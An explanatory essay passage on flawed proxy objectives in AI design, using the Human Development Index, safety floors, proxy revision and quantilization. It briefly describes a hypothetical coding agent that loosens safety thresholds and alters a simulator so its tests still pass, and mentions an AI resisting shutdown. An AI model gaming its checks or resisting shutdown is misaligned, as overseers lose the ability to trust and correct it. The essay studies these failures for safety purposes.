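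This helps only where the reward models disagree. If none of them measures a value, they may all give a high score to an answer that destroys it. Neth makes the same point about using a set of proxies. Changing the formula also doesn't protect omitted attributes. If an objective includes only nine of ten attributes, an optimizer has the same incentive to use up the tenth whether the nine are combined as a geometric mean or a sum.

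### What happened to the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) scores countries on life expectancy, schooling and income, and combines the scores into the Human Development Index. Until 2010, the index was the plain average of the three scores. UNDP then switched to their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, to make it harder for a high achievement in one dimension to substitute for a low one in another (*Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development*, 2010).

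In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score under the new formula unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. This implied value of a year of life was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. It was over 17,000 times higher in the richest countries than in Zimbabwe, although average income was only 460 times higher.

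We can reproduce the low figure from the limits that UNDP used. Life expectancy scores zero at 20 years, and income, which enters as a logarithm, scores zero at $163. With average income Y and life expectancy L, the value of a small change in life expectancy, per year, is

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20).

For a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, close to Zimbabwe's position at the time, this is 50 cents. A plain average of the same scores would give $18. The results differ because the country's income score is only 0.01, while its life expectancy score is 0.43. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in the much lower income score can offset a loss of years of life. UNDP wanted to stop countries from making up for a serious shortfall with gains elsewhere, but here the rule protects income at the expense of life.

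The result also depends on where the scale starts. If income scored zero at $100 instead of $163, the year would be worth about $3.70 under the same formula, seven times as much.

*What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, defends the new formula by arguing that people benefit more from an improvement in something when they have less of it. It adds that critics should judge the method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. But an exchange rate of 50 cents for a year of life is a reason to doubt the principle, or at least how UNDP applied it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the new index, called it incorrect to calculate such tradeoffs yet criticized the old index for assuming they were constant.

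The change affected schooling as well as life expectancy. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative. The formulas in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) imply that an extra year of life used to add the same amount to every country's score. Among countries with the same life expectancy, it now adds more where people are richer and better educated.

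An AI designer who replaces a sum with a product could make the same mistake. Lowering σ changes the exchange rates everywhere and favours whichever attribute is closest to zero on its scale. Before using such an objective, the designer should calculate the exchange rates it implies in the states the system is likely to encounter.

### Setting floors

Setting a minimum level for each value avoids the need to know how much of one value would make up for a loss of another. In 1952, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for renewable resources such as soil and wildlife. Society would keep enough of each to avoid irreversible loss, and above that level it could weigh costs and benefits as usual. Developers can do something similar in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to combine rewards, including maximizing a main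 reward subject to constraints on the others.

A floor on food protects the music lover whatever her σ is, but somebody has to know that food matters and measure it. An optimizer that gains nothing from extra food also tends to supply only the minimum. Suppose she needs 2 units of food and the assistant's measurements have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. She then falls short about half the time with a floor of 2, and about 2 per cent of the time with a floor of 3. The safety margin therefore has to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about how much she needs.

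A capable system might also change the measurement. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent whose objective depends on the number of power cuts and whether its software passes safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces the number of power cuts but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

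Several floors may be impossible to meet at once. With 10 units of resources, nobody can provide at least 4 units of each of three things. If 20 floors each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being achievable, the chance that all of them were achievable would be only 36 per cent. When the floors can't all be met, the designer must say which shortfalls are worse, which brings back the exchange rates that the floors were supposed to avoid. Ranking the floors in strict order avoids exchange rates, but it would sacrifice everything lower on the list for tiny gains at the top, like the rule that forbade driving to the pharmacy.

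The economist Richard Bishop suggested in 1978 that society should keep to a safe minimum standard unless the cost is unacceptably high. This rule is sensible for a legislature, which can decide what is unacceptable when the case arises, but a designer who writes the exception into a fixed objective has to decide in advance.

### Leaving everything else alone

A designer could tell the system to leave unchanged whatever its objective doesn't mention, instead of setting a floor for each attribute. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this removes the danger. Suppose the proxy is true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their present levels. As long as the agent keeps them there, proxy utility equals true utility, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2). This holds for every σ because the agent never trades a mentioned attribute for an unmentioned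 one.

But it also forgoes exchanges that would help. If the music lover's food stays at 5 units and her σ is ½, her utility can never exceed 10, however much music the assistant provides. And if she is using her whole budget, the assistant can do nothing for her, even if she has far too much food and hardly any music.

It is also hard to tell an agent to leave something alone without naming it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that researchers have tried to limit changes to the world as a whole, but expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Almost any useful action changes many things, so the agent needs a way to distinguish the changes people care about from those they don't.

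### Revising the objective

People usually revise an objective after writing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. In the worst case, the agent could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain in its objective, before the designer could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once (Proposition 3).

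Assuming that the agent is efficient gives a better result. An efficient agent lowers an attribute that the proxy leaves out only as far as needed to raise the attributes it includes. The designer should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently do the most good per unit of resources. Theorem 3 shows that near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility.

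The paper's example is a content-recommendation system with a limit on the sum of squares. In the table, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6 each. The proxy counts revenue and engagement, which have the highest sensitivity.

| What happens | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 6 each | 14 |
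| The system optimizes the proxy fully | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 |
| It holds diversity and well-being constant | 3.74 each | 6 each | 19.5 |
| The designer stops it when all sensitivities are equal | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |

In the last row, the system has lowered diversity and well-being equally, and the designer has stopped it at the best feasible state. If she had waited any longer, true utility would have started to fall.

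The guarantee in Theorem 3 can stop applying before the system reaches its best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes, and the system has 3 units of three attributes and 8.54 of the fourth. The three scarce attributes are equally sensitive, so no two of them are more sensitive than the third, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining both methods. In each round, the designer includes the most and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the agent holds the others constant. The first round brings one scarce attribute and the plentiful one to 6.40 each. Two more rounds bring all four to 5, and true utility rises from 17.5 to 18.8, 19.4 and then 20. By Proposition 5, this procedure converges to a best state if utility and costs have suitable shapes.

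For this, the designer needs to know only which attribute would benefit most from extra resources and which would benefit least, not the value of σ. In the equal-weight CES function with equal costs, the scarcest attribute is the most sensitive whatever σ is.

But she must revise the proxy before the agent can leave the region where that proxy is reliable, or Proposition 4 no longer guarantees improvement. If that region extends 1 unit in every direction and the agent moves 0.1 units a day, she must revise it at least every ten days. If the agent were a hundred times as fast, she would have to revise it at least every 2.4 hours. The agent must also let her change its objective.

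Neth replies that this remedy requires measurements the designer can't make. Any attribute may need to be in the proxy at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. She must also measure true utility to work out their sensitivities, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. Holding the remaining attributes constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them.

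This objection counts more against the guarantee than against the practice of changing proxies. People can often tell that a neglected thing has become urgent without being able to measure it precisely, and Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm. He also suggests a less demanding rule, which is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. It doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, because things may get worse from the start.

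The decline may be hard to notice in time. In the earlier example where the assistant moves one unit of money a week from food to music, the music lover loses only 2 per cent of her utility in the first week if σ is 1, and 4 per cent if σ is ½. Ordinary ups and downs could hide either loss. If σ is 1 and each effect takes three weeks to show, she notices the first loss in week four, when she has already lost 40 per cent.

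Neth adds that a decline can have other causes, such as a natural disaster or somebody else's sabotage, in which case stopping a useful system would be a mistake. Favourable events could also hide the damage done by a harmful system. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off. He still thinks ensuring that a system will accept shutdown is probably more manageable than finding the right proxy for every state.

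### Optimizing less

A designer can also keep a faulty objective but limit how strongly the system pursues it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, which she called quantilization. As Cross and colleagues describe it, a quantilizer picks at random from the top q proportion of actions instead of always taking the best one. A base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, determines how common each action is.

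Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans. The proxy scores all of them correctly except one, a disaster that it scores highest. The other plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The last two columns give the average result when the disaster is worth −1,000 and when it is worth −100,000.

| Choice | Chance of disaster | Average if disaster is −1,000 | Average if disaster is −100,000 |
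|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | −1,000 | −100,000 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 89 | −902 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 94 | −5 |
| Top half | 0.02% | 75 | 55 |
| Any plan | 0.01% | 50 | 40 |

Choosing from the top proportion q multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. If the base plans are safe enough, the designer can therefore limit the expected harm without knowing which plans are dangerous or what people value. The right q depends on how bad a disaster would be. In the table, choosing from the top tenth is best with the smaller disaster, but choosing from the top half is better with the larger one.

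The risk adds up over many decisions. A system that picked a thousand plans from the top tenth would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10 per cent for a system that picked a thousand plans at random.

A quantilizer is also much better at avoiding rare disasters than steady neglect. Suppose every possible division of the music lover's budget is equally likely under the base distribution, and the proxy counts only music. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of these plans leaves her with between 0 and 1 unit of food. At σ = 1, she gets 41 per cent of the best possible utility on average, compared with 79 per cent under a random plan and nothing under full optimization. At σ = ½, the quantilizer's average falls to 19 per cent.

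Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result in favour of moderate optimization, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start with a mixture of the policies that seem best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then raises the expected proxy score but is penalized for moving away from that mixture. They prove in Theorem 3 that even if the proxy contains very little information about the true reward, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure do better than the starting mixture. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

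For example, suppose half the starting policies have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0, and the other half have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.8. One policy in a billion has a proxy score of 5 and a true value of −1. The agent shifts probability towards high-scoring policies by the same formula as in the railway example, with λ as the optimization pressure.

| λ | Expected true value |
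|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.09 |
| 6 | −0.97 |

The best setting is close to the disastrous ones. The theorem shows that a good level of pressure exists, but not how to find it. In this example, someone who raised λ step by step would have seen steady improvement almost until the collapse.

Weak optimization also gives up benefits. If one plan in a million in the base distribution would cure a disease, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent finds it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The early-stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested also gave up some of the achievable reward. Marklund and colleagues note that very capable AI is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do, and a system that stays close to what people would do anyway gives up much of that promise. They suggest that continual learning might reduce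 this loss. Designers could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or use its surroundings to infer what they want.

### When nobody knows σ

In the earlier fixed-budget examples, treating complements as substitutes could destroy everything, while treating substitutes as complements usually did less harm with two goods, which favours caution. But a capable system may also offer enormous gains, and then wrongly refusing an exchange can lose more than wrongly accepting one.

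Suppose the music lover has 100 units of each good and doesn't know whether her σ is 2 or ½. A system offers her several exchanges.

| Offer | Food | Music | Utility if σ = 2 | Utility if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small exchange | 80 | 200 | 133 | 114 |
| Larger exchange | 50 | 400 | 183 | 89 |
| Extreme exchange | 2 | 10,000 | 2,571 | 4 |

The small exchange is an improvement whether or not the goods are substitutes, so she can accept it without knowing σ. With the larger exchange, she gains 83 if they are substitutes and loses 11 if they aren't. If she maximizes expected utility on this scale, she should accept unless she is at least 88 per cent sure that σ is ½.

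The extreme exchange would leave her with either 26 times as much utility or almost nothing. If each extra unit of utility matters equally to her, a 4 per cent chance that σ is 2 is enough to justify the exchange. If she cares about proportional changes, so that doubling her utility is as good as halving it is bad, she needs a chance of about 50 per cent. If she measures value by −1/U, which puts much more weight on the worst results, she needs 96 per cent. People who agree about the probability that a value is irreplaceable can therefore still disagree about whether to risk it.

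Caution is easier to justify if the loss would be permanent and waiting might reveal more about σ, as with the town's wetland. It is also easier to justify if protecting the value at risk requires little sacrifice. Suppose the system can keep her food at 100 units if she gives up some of the 10,000 units of music. To avoid the extreme exchange, she should give up at most 98 units of music if the goods are perfect substitutes, about 1,640 if σ is 2, and 9,998 if σ is ½. If keeping the food takes 1,000 units of music, she should give them up whether σ is 2 or ½. If the goods turn out to be perfect substitutes, she will have lost about 9 per cent of her utility by doing so.
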